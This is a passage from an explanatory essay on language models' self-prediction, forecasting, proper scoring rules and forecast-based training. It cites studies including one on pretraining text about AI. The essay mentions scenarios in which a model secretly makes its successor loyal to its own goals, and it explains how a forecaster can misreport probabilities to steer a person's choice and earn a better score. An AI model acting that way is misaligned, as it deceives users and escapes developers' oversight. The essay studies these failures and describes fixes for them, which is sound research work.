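All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour. But after training, Qwen's predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say this about Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but the effect is clearer for Qwen in their figures. They call this a fixed-point problem. A trained model's description of itself is right only if training on a record of its behaviour leaves that behaviour more or less unchanged.

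The improvement was also narrow. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict features of their answer to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of how it behaves across many situations hardly improved, with the correlation going from +0.18 to +0.19.

### Predicting success at a task

A model's claim that it can do something is easier to check than a claim about its character, because ability can be tested with clear results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't.

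In a second experiment, the researchers offered models a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. If p is the probability of success, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. A model that puts p at 80% expects to gain 60 cents per contract, but at the true average of 50% its expected gain is zero.

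The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but they lost money because those estimates were inaccurate. Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, came to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 made almost no change to its behavior.

Working on a task didn't reliably make the predictions better. In the third experiment, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked through longer programming tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a similar problem with finished work. They gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and had a second copy of each model review the result without running it:

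| Model | Tasks solved | Average predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions almost equally, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have worked about as well.

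Newer models solve many more such tasks, and this alone could close the gap. A model that always predicts 77% will look calibrated once it succeeds 77% of the time, even though its predictions don't distinguish the tasks it will fail from those it will solve.

Better-than-chance prediction also doesn't prove that a model knows its own abilities, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of factual knowledge, models that saw the exact questions predicted their own scores about as well when asked how AI agents in general would do (+0.40) as when asked how they themselves would do (+0.43). The average score of the other models predicted each model's score far better (+0.83). Barkan and colleagues asked each model only about itself, so their results can't show whether the models knew their own abilities or only how hard the tasks were.

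### Is anything up to a model?

"I won't" sounds like a decision rather than a forecast. Whether it can be one depends on whether anything is up to a model.

Suppose the school's chatbot does have access to the exam paper. It is able to show Maya the paper or withhold it, and whether she sees it depends on which it does. That meets two of the three conditions for an outcome to be up to an agent. The third, that the agent hasn't yet decided, is disputed. Some people would say that a language model never decides anything, because its output follows from its parameters, its input and some random numbers. But Maya's choice to study may likewise follow from the state of her brain, and we still say that studying is up to her.

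It is more useful to ask whether the chatbot's action responds to reasons. If it withholds the exam paper before the exam but shares it once the school has published it, its behaviour depends on the relevant facts, as a decision would. A vending machine can also produce either of two outcomes, but telling it about the buyer's allergies doesn't change what it sells. Anyone can test whether the chatbot responds to reasons without settling whether it has a mind.

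Even on this generous reading, much less is up to the chatbot than "I will never" suggests. A promise to Maya stays in the text of her conversation and can influence the rest of it, but unless someone stores the promise, it has no effect on the thousands of other conversations the same model is having. How the model behaves across all of them depends mainly on its training, which is up to the developer.

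Anthropic treats Claude as something that can hold and act on commitments. Askell and colleagues say in the constitution that Claude should feel free to think of its values as its own. They ask it to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and hope that, if it has good values, "it would make the same choice in our shoes". But they don't want its safety to depend on that agreement, because training may have given it flawed values that it isn't aware of.

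The same document lists trying "to accurately predict your own behaviors when asked to do so" as a safe behaviour. Claude is therefore supposed to be committed to behaving safely and also to predict accurately how often it will fail to do so.

The opposing view is that "I won't" is only a prediction about a trained system, and often a poor one. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that people should treat a model's statements about itself as generic forecasts that need checking, which fits this view, though they don't discuss whether models make choices. On this view, the commitment adds nothing, and a developer who wants to know what Claude will do should measure its behavior.

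### Can a model both commit and predict?

Suppose tests show that the school's chatbot leaks the exam paper in 2% of conversations. It could tell the head teacher, "I'm going to keep the paper secret. In tests I've leaked it about 2 times in 100, so you should move the file." The first sentence states an intention, the second gives a forecast, and the head teacher can use both. Likewise, a careful nurse can intend to give every patient the right dose, know that nurses sometimes make mistakes, and ask a colleague to check.

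The two requests are harder to combine when failure is likely. "I'll keep the paper back, but I'll probably show it to you" sounds insincere, as does the marathon runner who resolves to train while expecting to give up. The forecast matters more in that case, because the head teacher needs to know that the chatbot's resolution can't be relied on.

An accurate forecast is also harder to make if the forecast affects what the chatbot does. Let r(q) be the chance that it leaks the paper after forecasting a chance of q. The forecast is accurate only if r(q) = q. For example, if r(q) = 0.01 + 0.5q, the accurate forecast is 2%, because 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02. If r has no jumps, at least one accurate forecast exists. Bob always defies his forecast, so his behaviour flips at 50% and he has no accurate forecast.

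There can also be more than one accurate forecast. If the chatbot would leak 2% of the time after forecasting 2%, and 60% of the time after forecasting 60%, both forecasts would be accurate. The chatbot couldn't then choose between them on accuracy alone, but a commitment to safety would favour 2%. None of these studies measured whether a chatbot's forecast changes its later behaviour in the same conversation, so this is only a possible way for the two requests to support each other.

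In practice, a weak basis for the forecast is a bigger obstacle than any contradiction. Under the constitution, Claude doesn't have to assume it resembles other AI models in its values or character. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that this is a bad starting point for a forecast, though it may be good advice about identity. To predict itself accurately, a Claude model should start with how similar models have behaved in tests, and depart from that only if it has evidence about itself.

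### When descriptions of AI change AI

If models learn what to say about themselves from text about AI, they may learn how to behave from it too. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different collections of text. One model trained on ordinary web text, and a second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two others trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

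They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers or users would want. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Some of the scenarios had matching synthetic documents and others had none. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any further training:

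| Text about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Because the researchers chose the text, these differences are effects of the text. In the terms used for Maya's exam, adding good examples instead of nothing changed the probability of a misaligned choice by 0.36. The developer has that control, since a model doesn't choose what it learns from.

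Part of the effect remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The scenarios are very different from real behaviour. Each one offers a single choice between two written options, and the models are small. Before the later training, such a model only predicts text, so its "choice" is a prediction of what an AI assistant would pick. At that stage, "I would" and "I will" come from the same calculation, and changing what the model predicts about AIs also changes what it does.

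This is a reason to be careful about describing a possible failing as a likely one. Suppose tests find that 2% of school chatbots leak an exam paper, and an article reports that "AI assistants leak exam papers". The article overstates the risk to its readers. If developers later train new models on it, those models may also learn that AI assistants typically leak exam papers.

But the evidence for that second harm is weak. Examples of bad behaviour raised the misaligned share by only 6 points on scenarios they matched and not at all on the rest. After the later training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples had a much larger effect, and many of them present misbehaviour as an option the AI considers and rejects, rather than leaving it out.

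Tice and colleagues didn't vary how likely the documents made misbehaviour sound, so their experiment can't show whether "AIs could do this" affects a model differently from "AIs will probably do this". A follow-up could keep the scenarios the same and change only that wording. For now, their results give no reason to hide known failures, since removing most of the text about AI worked less well than adding good examples. Hiding failures would also mean that a school never hears about the 2% and has no reason to move the file.

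## How to elicit and score the distinction

A test that has a model choose one label for each event, "likely", "up to someone" or "merely possible", can mark true answers wrong, because more than one label can apply. Maya's turning up for the exam, for example, is very likely and also up to her. If the answer key lists only "likely", a model that answers "up to someone" loses a point. Allowing several labels would fix that, but the labels would still be too coarse. "Up to someone" doesn't identify the person, and "likely" covers both 55% and 95%.

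No published test appears to score all three notions together. Lee and colleagues came close with simulated worlds, but they tested rare events and interventions in different simulators. The prompts in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) have separate fields for a probability and a decision, and present the same event as a reason to intervene, to buy insurance or to bet. The format proposed below has a separate field for each notion.

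### An answer with separate fields

| Field | Answer for Maya | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability | 55% that she passes | Results of many students with similar forecasts |
| Who can change it | Maya, by studying or not | Whether she is able to do both, is still undecided, and would change the result |
| Probability under each option | 80% if she studies, 40% if she doesn't | Random assignment, or a simulator that can run both options |
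| Possible but improbable | A flood cancels the exam: 0.1% | Records of many exams, or many runs of a simulator |

Testers can also ask, in a separate conversation, how likely Maya is to study. She doesn't need this probability, 37.5%, to decide, but testers can use it to check the other numbers.

A name in the second field shouldn't earn much credit, because a model could always name whoever is asking. The gap between the probabilities it gives for each option is harder to fake. A model that names Maya but gives 56% and 54% for her two options has missed most of her influence on the outcome.

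The last field, for events that are merely possible, needs a limit because a model could list unlikely events such as meteorite strikes and gas leaks indefinitely. One rule would be to accept at most three events, each with a probability below 5% and a large effect on the outcome. Testers would then score the probabilities and check for serious risks that the model left out.

The fields are for scoring, and users don't need to see them. A chatbot could tell Maya, "Studying would raise your chance of passing from about 40% to about 80%," without mentioning the flood.

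### Scoring rare possibilities

The Brier score is a poor test of the last field. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and one model assigns it 10% while another assigns it 0.01%. The table shows how much worse each model's expected score is than it would be at 1%. The logarithmic score, or log score, is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to what happened, so lower is again better.

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log score |
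|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.10 bits |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.05 bits |

The Brier score depends on the difference between the forecast and the true probability. If the true probability is 1% and the forecast is 0.01%, the difference is less than one percentage point, so the score barely penalizes a hundredfold underestimate that could ruin an insurer. The log score penalizes it much more heavily but still treats a tenfold overestimate, a forecast of 10%, as twice as bad. Neither score accounts for how much harm the event would do.

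*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains the difference between the Brier and log scores using small errors. The Brier penalty for an error of a given size is the same whatever the true probability, but the log penalty is larger near 0% and 100%. For a small error, the log penalty is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%.

Averaging scores across questions makes the problem worse. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions about coin-toss events and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses has an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses scores about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

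The log score also has a drawback, because it gives a model an infinite penalty for saying 0% if the event happens. Developers often avoid this by setting a floor, but *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that a floor can stop the score from being proper. Suppose the score counts any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%. If a forecaster believes a flood has a 0.05% chance, saying 0% gets the same penalty as saying 0.05% if the flood happens, and a slightly better score if it doesn't. With this floor, anyone who believes an event has less than about a 0.27% chance does best by saying 0%. Maya's flood is below that threshold, so the score rewards a model for calling a merely possible event impossible.

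In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) instead clip the forecast itself, treating anything below 0.1% as 0.1%. This doesn't reward saying 0%, but forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million get the same score.

They also use a proper score called Beta(2,8), which puts more weight on errors at low probabilities. The weight peaks at 12.5% and falls towards zero as the probability approaches zero. Below about 1.6%, Beta(2,8) gives errors less weight than the Brier score does, so it is less suited to merely possible events that are this unlikely.

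Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a loss for much rarer events, with chances between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. If the truth is q and the forecast is p, the loss is

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero, and α controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. If we ignore ε, α = 0 gives half the squared error, which ranks forecasts exactly as the Brier score does. At α = 1.5, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate receive the same penalty. At α = 2, the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times as large (6.7 against 1.4). Someone checking a nuclear plant might choose 2, while someone worried about false alarms might choose less than 1.5.

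Parulekar and Liu compare estimates with known true probabilities, which is hard to do outside a simulator. Even in a simulator, an event that never occurs in 1,000 replays could still have a probability of about 0.3%, so testers shouldn't mark it as impossible unless the simulator's rules exclude it.

The proposed format could reasonably use the Brier score for the overall probability and the log score, without a floor, for the rare events. The instructions could forbid 0% for anything the evidence doesn't rule out.

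### When people try only one option

The third field is harder to score because Maya will either study or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. If the forecast also influences her choice, a forecaster can gain by misreporting.

Suppose Ben has a 50% chance of passing if he studies and a 10% chance if he doesn't. He asks a model for both numbers and picks the option with the higher chance of passing. If the model reports them honestly, Ben studies, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. If it reports 5% for studying and 10% for not studying, Ben doesn't study, and its expected score is 0.09. The false answer gets the better score, and because Ben never studied, nobody finds out that the 5% was wrong.

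If developers reward a model for forecasts that score well after people have acted on them, training can favour forecasts that steer people towards predictable outcomes, even if the model has no goals.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes the same problem in decision markets, where experts bet on the outcome of each option before a manager picks one. Suppose the market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who thinks A's chance is 70% can profit from correcting the market only if the manager hires A. So the expert has a reason to push B's price below 70%, even though 80% was right.

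Their remedy is to choose at random, give every option some chance, and divide the score by the chance of the option that was picked. Suppose Ben's school gives the option with the higher forecast a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance:

| Forecast if Ben studies / doesn't | Expected Brier score | Expected score after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 10% (honest) | 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.234 | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 |
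| 5% / 10% (misreported) | 0.1 × 0.4525 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.126 | 0.4525 + 0.09 = 0.5425 |

The 0.4525 is the expected Brier score for saying 5% when the truth is 50%. Random choice alone isn't enough, because the misreport still scores better in the middle column. Dividing by 0.1 makes the score for the less likely option ten times as large, which exactly offsets the fact that it is picked only a tenth of the time. Each forecast then counts as if the school were certain to test it, so an honest forecast has the best expected score.

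Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make an honest forecast of every option the uniquely best report only if every option has some chance of being chosen. They also show that the less often the decision maker risks a worse option, the more that option's score must be scaled up when it is chosen. If the school gives the worse option only a 1% chance, it has to multiply that option's score by 100, so one unlucky result can outweigh all the others.

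It would also be unethical for a school to stop one student in ten from studying. It could send reminders at random, but that would only test forecasts about reminders. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that people often can't commit to choosing a bad option at random, and may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each option.

Hudson instead has two or more forecasters compete and scores each by how much better it does than the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering Ben towards a predictable outcome, because that makes its rivals' task easier too. The decision maker can always take the best option. In the basic version, though, the score gives forecasters no reason to be exact about an option nobody takes, and the proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

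### Scoring a recommendation

A decision maker can also ask a single expert only for a recommendation. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that the decision maker can often reward the expert for recommending the option the decision maker would prefer, without having to choose at random.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out what else such an expert can be rewarded for revealing. Their method amounts to selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a share pays $1 if Ben passes, and the expert can buy any fraction of one share at a price that rises steadily from $0 to $1 as it buys more. An expert who recommends studying should buy until the price reaches 50 cents, which reveals that it gives Ben a 50% chance of passing if he studies. This half share costs 12.5 cents and pays 25 cents on average, for an expected profit of 12.5 cents. Recommending that Ben not study would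 bring an expected profit of only half a cent, so the expert does better by giving honest advice.

With several experts, nobody may bet against the project, because they could then profit from bad advice.

Leaving aside evidence that the decision maker observes separately, a score that always rewards the right recommendation can strictly reward honesty about only one other thing, the expected value of the recommended option. Ben learns that he should study and that he has a 50% chance if he does, but the score gives the expert no reason to report the 10% chance if he doesn't, so Ben can't tell how much studying matters.

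The result is even less helpful for rare events. Suppose a surgeon recommends the operation with the best average outcome, but it has a 1% chance of killing the patient. The score can reward the surgeon for reporting the average, but not specifically for reporting the 1%. Decision scoring rules are therefore better suited to getting a recommendation than to filling in the proposed fields, which they do poorly.

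Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found a partial solution to this. If the decision maker knows that the options always differ in expected value by at least some amount, she can add an ordinary proper score for the recommended option's forecast, kept too small to change the recommendation. But she has to know that minimum difference before asking.

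### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect an outcome without anyone choosing between listed options. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the chance of a bank run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In their formula, if the AI publishes p, the chance of a run becomes

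f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is accurate when f(p) = p, which is true at 10%, 60% and 90%. Putting the formula into the Brier score gives these results:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasting a 100% chance of a bank run gets the best score, even though that forecast isn't accurate and nearly guarantees a run. An honest forecast of 10% would have left the bank fairly safe. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper score, and that under fairly mild assumptions the highest-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. For yes-or-no events, they can design scores that make the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like, if the forecast's influence is limited. They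 show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists, as with Bob, who always defies the forecast about him. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. No wave follows a forecast above 50%, but a wave is certain if the forecast is 50% or less, because the government doesn't impose distancing.

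Their October 2025 paper shows that conditioning can solve this part of the problem. A forecaster can say, "There will be a wave without distancing and no wave with it." This stays correct whatever the government does in response, because the forecast affects the wave only through distancing and nothing else affects both. If the forecast also made people stay at home voluntarily, conditioning on the government's decision wouldn't be enough.

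A correct forecast then exists, but ordinary proper scores still don't reliably reward it, because the forecast still influences which option people take, and so which number gets scored, as it did for Ben. Boeken and colleagues prove that this failure is general, even when conditioning has made the correct forecast independent of what the forecaster says.

Another proposal, besides rewarding the decision maker's own success, is to subtract an estimate of the part of the score that comes from chance. If the forecast is that 10% of students who don't study will pass, and 10 of 100 such students do, the forecast's estimated error is about zero. It gets no extra credit because the outcome was easy to predict, which removes the advantage of steering people towards predictable options. But if nobody studies, a false forecast that 5% of those who study would pass still goes unpunished, so checking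 the forecasts for both options still requires people to try both.

### What consistency checks catch

Testers can find some mistakes without waiting for an outcome, by checking whether a model's answers fit together. These made-up answers about Maya all fail such a check:

| Answer | Problem |
|---|---|
| 70% overall, 80% if she studies, 40% if she doesn't, and a 37.5% chance that she studies | The last three numbers imply 55% overall. |
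| Maya can change her chance, which is 55% whether or not she studies. | Her choice makes no difference, so she can't change it by studying. |
| Maya has the option of postponing the exam, and it is impossible for her to postpone it. | An option has to be something she is able to do. |
| A flood is merely possible, with a 30% chance. | A 30% chance is too high to be merely possible. |

An option can still have a probability of zero, so "open to her" and "she won't" don't conflict.

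The check in the first row uses the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied it to seven models, asking for each number in a separate conversation so that no model could see its other answers. The questions might ask how likely it is that a claim is true, that its source is careful, and that the claim is true if the source is or isn't careful. Across 90 comparisons, direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the answers implied by their other numbers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. In four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol to a small degree, gaps remained when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors.

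Nearly all the models passed a similar check on interventions, but those questions came with a complete table of counts, so the models only had to do the calculation. The comparison also included only five models. Potash kept the true probabilities of the events between 10% and 90%, so the study doesn't cover rare possibilities.

The law of total probability applies to conditional forecasts, but not always to the interventional forecasts used for options. In the earlier example of a law passed after a shock, the overall chance of a disaster is 6.24%, but averaging the two interventional forecasts by how likely the law is to pass gives 6.65%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the shock affects both the law and the disaster. A tester who required them to match would mark an accurate model wrong. The check is safe in Maya's case only because the example assumes that nothing affects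 both whether she studies and whether she passes.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at a model's stated probabilities. In one example, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two separate ranges of a stock's return, but 81.67% to the two together. A bettor who splits a $1 stake equally among the three events, betting for each separate range and against the combined one, makes 1.1 cents whatever happens.

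Consistency varied by a factor of about 100 across 15 models, far more than accuracy did, though more consistent models tended to be more accurate. For the model Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, adding a news headline made forecasts less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase inconsistency tenfold. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly consistent.

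Forecasts corrected to pass one consistency check may still fail others. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks. The forecasts improved on those checks but not reliably on others, and they didn't become more accurate.

### What could make the scores misleading

Testers often ask models about events that have already been settled, and a model can sometimes infer the answer from the fact that it is known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, since a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. Search tools can also leak answers, because limiting results to old pages doesn't always work.

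Questions written from news reports are especially bad for testing rare events, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues trained a small model from 2021 on one such set of four-option questions. It got up to 80% right without any information about the events, compared with 25% for random guessing. A calibrated model would score badly if most of the "rare" events in a test had occurred.

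Wrong answer keys also matter more for rare events. If an event has a 0.1% chance and the key is wrong 1% of the time, the key will record it as happening about 1.1% of the time. Paleka, Goel and colleagues work out a simple case in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With a 1% error rate, a forecaster in that case gets the best log score by never going below about 2%. That would reward a model for giving Maya's flood a probability 20 times too high.

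Questions about control have no simple answer key. People may disagree about whether quitting is up to a smoker, and collecting more labels won't settle it. Asking annotators smaller questions would probably help, such as whether the smoker could phone the clinic tonight, whether she has already decided, and whether joining its program would change her chance of quitting. If annotators still disagree, testers could keep the range of answers or leave the case out, instead of marking the minority view wrong. Testers can measure the effect of joining in an experiment, so annotators needn't guess it.

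Models could also learn to copy the proposed format regardless of the question. A model might always name the user, put 40 points between the options and add a flood at 0.1%. That answer would be perfect for Maya but would make no sense for someone waiting for a lottery draw. Asking for all the fields in one reply makes such copying easier, because a model can adjust the numbers until they add up. Testers should also ask for each field separately and compare the answers.

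### Changing one thing at a time

The best defence is probably to use paired questions that change only one of the three notions. These are proposed variations on a question that gives all of Maya's figures:

| What changes | New version | What a correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The exam is harder, so her chances are 60% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. | The overall probability falls to 35%, but the gap between the options is still 40 points. |
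| Control | Her chances are 80% if the paper is easy and 40% if it is hard. There is a 37.5% chance that it is easy, and the board has already printed it. | The probabilities stay the same, but which one applies is no longer up to anyone. |
| Mere possibility | The exam is now in a hall that can't flood. | The flood disappears from the list, and the overall probability still rounds to 55%. |

A model should get credit only if it changes the right field by about the right amount and leaves the others unchanged. If it gives Maya the same advice when the paper is already printed, it hasn't accounted for her loss of control.

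The control pair is the easiest to get right by accident, because "studies" suggests a choice and "the paper" doesn't. Some versions should therefore mention a choice that is no longer open. For example, Maya may have decided last month not to take a course that would have helped, and it is now too late to join. Others should describe an open choice without using words such as "decide" or "choose". If a small classifier can predict the answers from the wording alone, the test needs new questions.

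Each pair also needs a comparison that changes only an irrelevant detail, such as Maya's name or the colour of the exam hall. Such details can shift a model's forecasts, so testers need to measure by how much. If changing her name moves the forecast by 10 points, a 10-point fall when the exam gets harder is no evidence that the model responded to the added difficulty. For questions about the model's own behaviour, testers should also ask about AI agents in general, to see whether its answer is specific to itself.

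## How to train the distinction

A score for forecasts can also serve as a reward in training. Developers already train models this way to estimate how likely events are. The method can't teach a model what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, and it teaches very little about remote possibilities, so both need other training signals.

### Learning from resolved questions

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on questions from the news. One asked whether the US government would suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. The training loop has six steps:

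1. Write a yes-or-no question with a deadline, and choose an earlier date for the forecast. For the tariffs this was January 15, 2026.
2. Give the model news published up to that date and nothing later.
3. Have the model reason and state a probability, eight separate times.
4. Use later news to settle the answer.
5. Score each of the eight probabilities against the answer.
6. Subtract the group's average score from each one. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

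The events are already over when training starts, so nobody has to wait for them. The model just doesn't see the later news.

Suppose a model gives four forecasts that Maya will pass, and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The table shows each forecast's reward minus the group's average:

| Forecast | If she passes | If she fails | Average over many students like Maya |
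|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.145 | +0.155 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.035 | +0.065 | +0.01 |
| 60% | +0.055 | −0.045 | +0.01 |
| 70% | +0.125 | −0.175 | −0.01 |

When one student passes, the highest forecast, 70%, scores best even though it is too high. But 55% of such students pass. Nobody has to tell the model that 55% is the right answer, because over many students the forecasts closest to it score best.

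### Five scores with the same ideal answer

Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. They trained five versions of the model, each with a different proper score as its reward. The five were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average length of answer (tokens) |
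|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

In the test set, 28.5% of the answers were "yes". Predicting a 28.5% chance of "yes" for every question would score 0.204. The original model beat that baseline by 0.018, and the best training roughly doubled the margin to 0.039. Taking the median of five answers from the original model, without any further training, lowered its score to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from the best training.

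The five scores may produce different forecasters, even though all of them reward an honest forecast most and should in theory lead to the same one. Training stops after a limited number of steps (200 here), and the scores push the model by different amounts along the way. For an event that happens, the log score's reward for raising the forecast slightly is five times as large at 10% as at 50%. Under the Brier score, it is only 1.8 times as large.

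The differences in the table are partly luck, because each row comes from one training run. When the researchers ran the log and Brier versions three times each, the log version had a slightly better Brier score on average (0.1651 against 0.1662). A subtler difference persisted, which the researchers estimated statistically: the Brier version's forecasts carried more information about what would happen, while the log version's had less random scatter. Scatter mostly cancels out when someone averages many answers, but not for a chatbot user who reads only one, which is an argument for the log score.

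### How large are the gains elsewhere?

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey this kind of training in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* and mostly describe the gains without figures. In one of their examples, a model with 14 billion parameters matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. They also describe a separate program that corrects a model's probabilities afterwards, which outperformed training specifically for forecasting. They recommend comparing the two with the same data and amount of computation. Otherwise, researchers may credit training with fixing a distortion that a simple correction could have removed.

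According to the survey, rewards based only on outcomes may encourage a model to fall back on base rates, like the forecaster who gives every student 55%. Market prices offer more frequent feedback, but a model trained on them may copy the traders' mistakes.

*AlphaBet*, from October 2026, reports larger gains, and its method also trains the model to find its own evidence. The researchers took GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from 2025, and 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched a news archive, read articles and ran calculations before each forecast. It forecast most events on several dates, using only the news available on each date, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 exercises. These are the results on two sets of later questions:

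| | Forecast-Dojo: top answer correct | Forecast-Dojo: Brier score | FutureX: top answer correct | FutureX: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |

(Many questions had more than two possible answers. This Brier score adds up the errors over all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

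After training, the model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo, but still worse than the crowd. The probability it gave to the correct answer was, on a geometric average, about 67% of the crowd's, up from 48% before training.

The gain came mostly from using evidence better rather than finding better evidence. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. Giving the same model the articles that the trained model had found improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model kept 0.035 of its 0.06 advantage when neither model had any articles, so part of what it learned was a better default, such as being less sure when it knows little.

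### How normalization can undo honesty

GRPO, a popular training method, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, as in step 6, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. *AlphaBet* proves that this division can make a model's best forecast differ from the true probability, even with a proper score.

For example, suppose an exam has a 20% chance of being postponed, and half of a model's forecasts are 10% and the other half 30%. Both are off by 10 points, so they have the same expected Brier score and training shouldn't favour either. These are their rewards relative to the group's average:

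| | 10%, not divided | 30%, not divided | 10%, divided | 30%, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed (20% of cases) | −0.16 | +0.16 | −1 | +1 |
| Not postponed (80% of cases) | +0.04 | −0.04 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

Without the division, the rare large loss exactly balances the frequent small gains. The division makes the loss and the gains the same size, so only their frequency matters, and training favours 10%.

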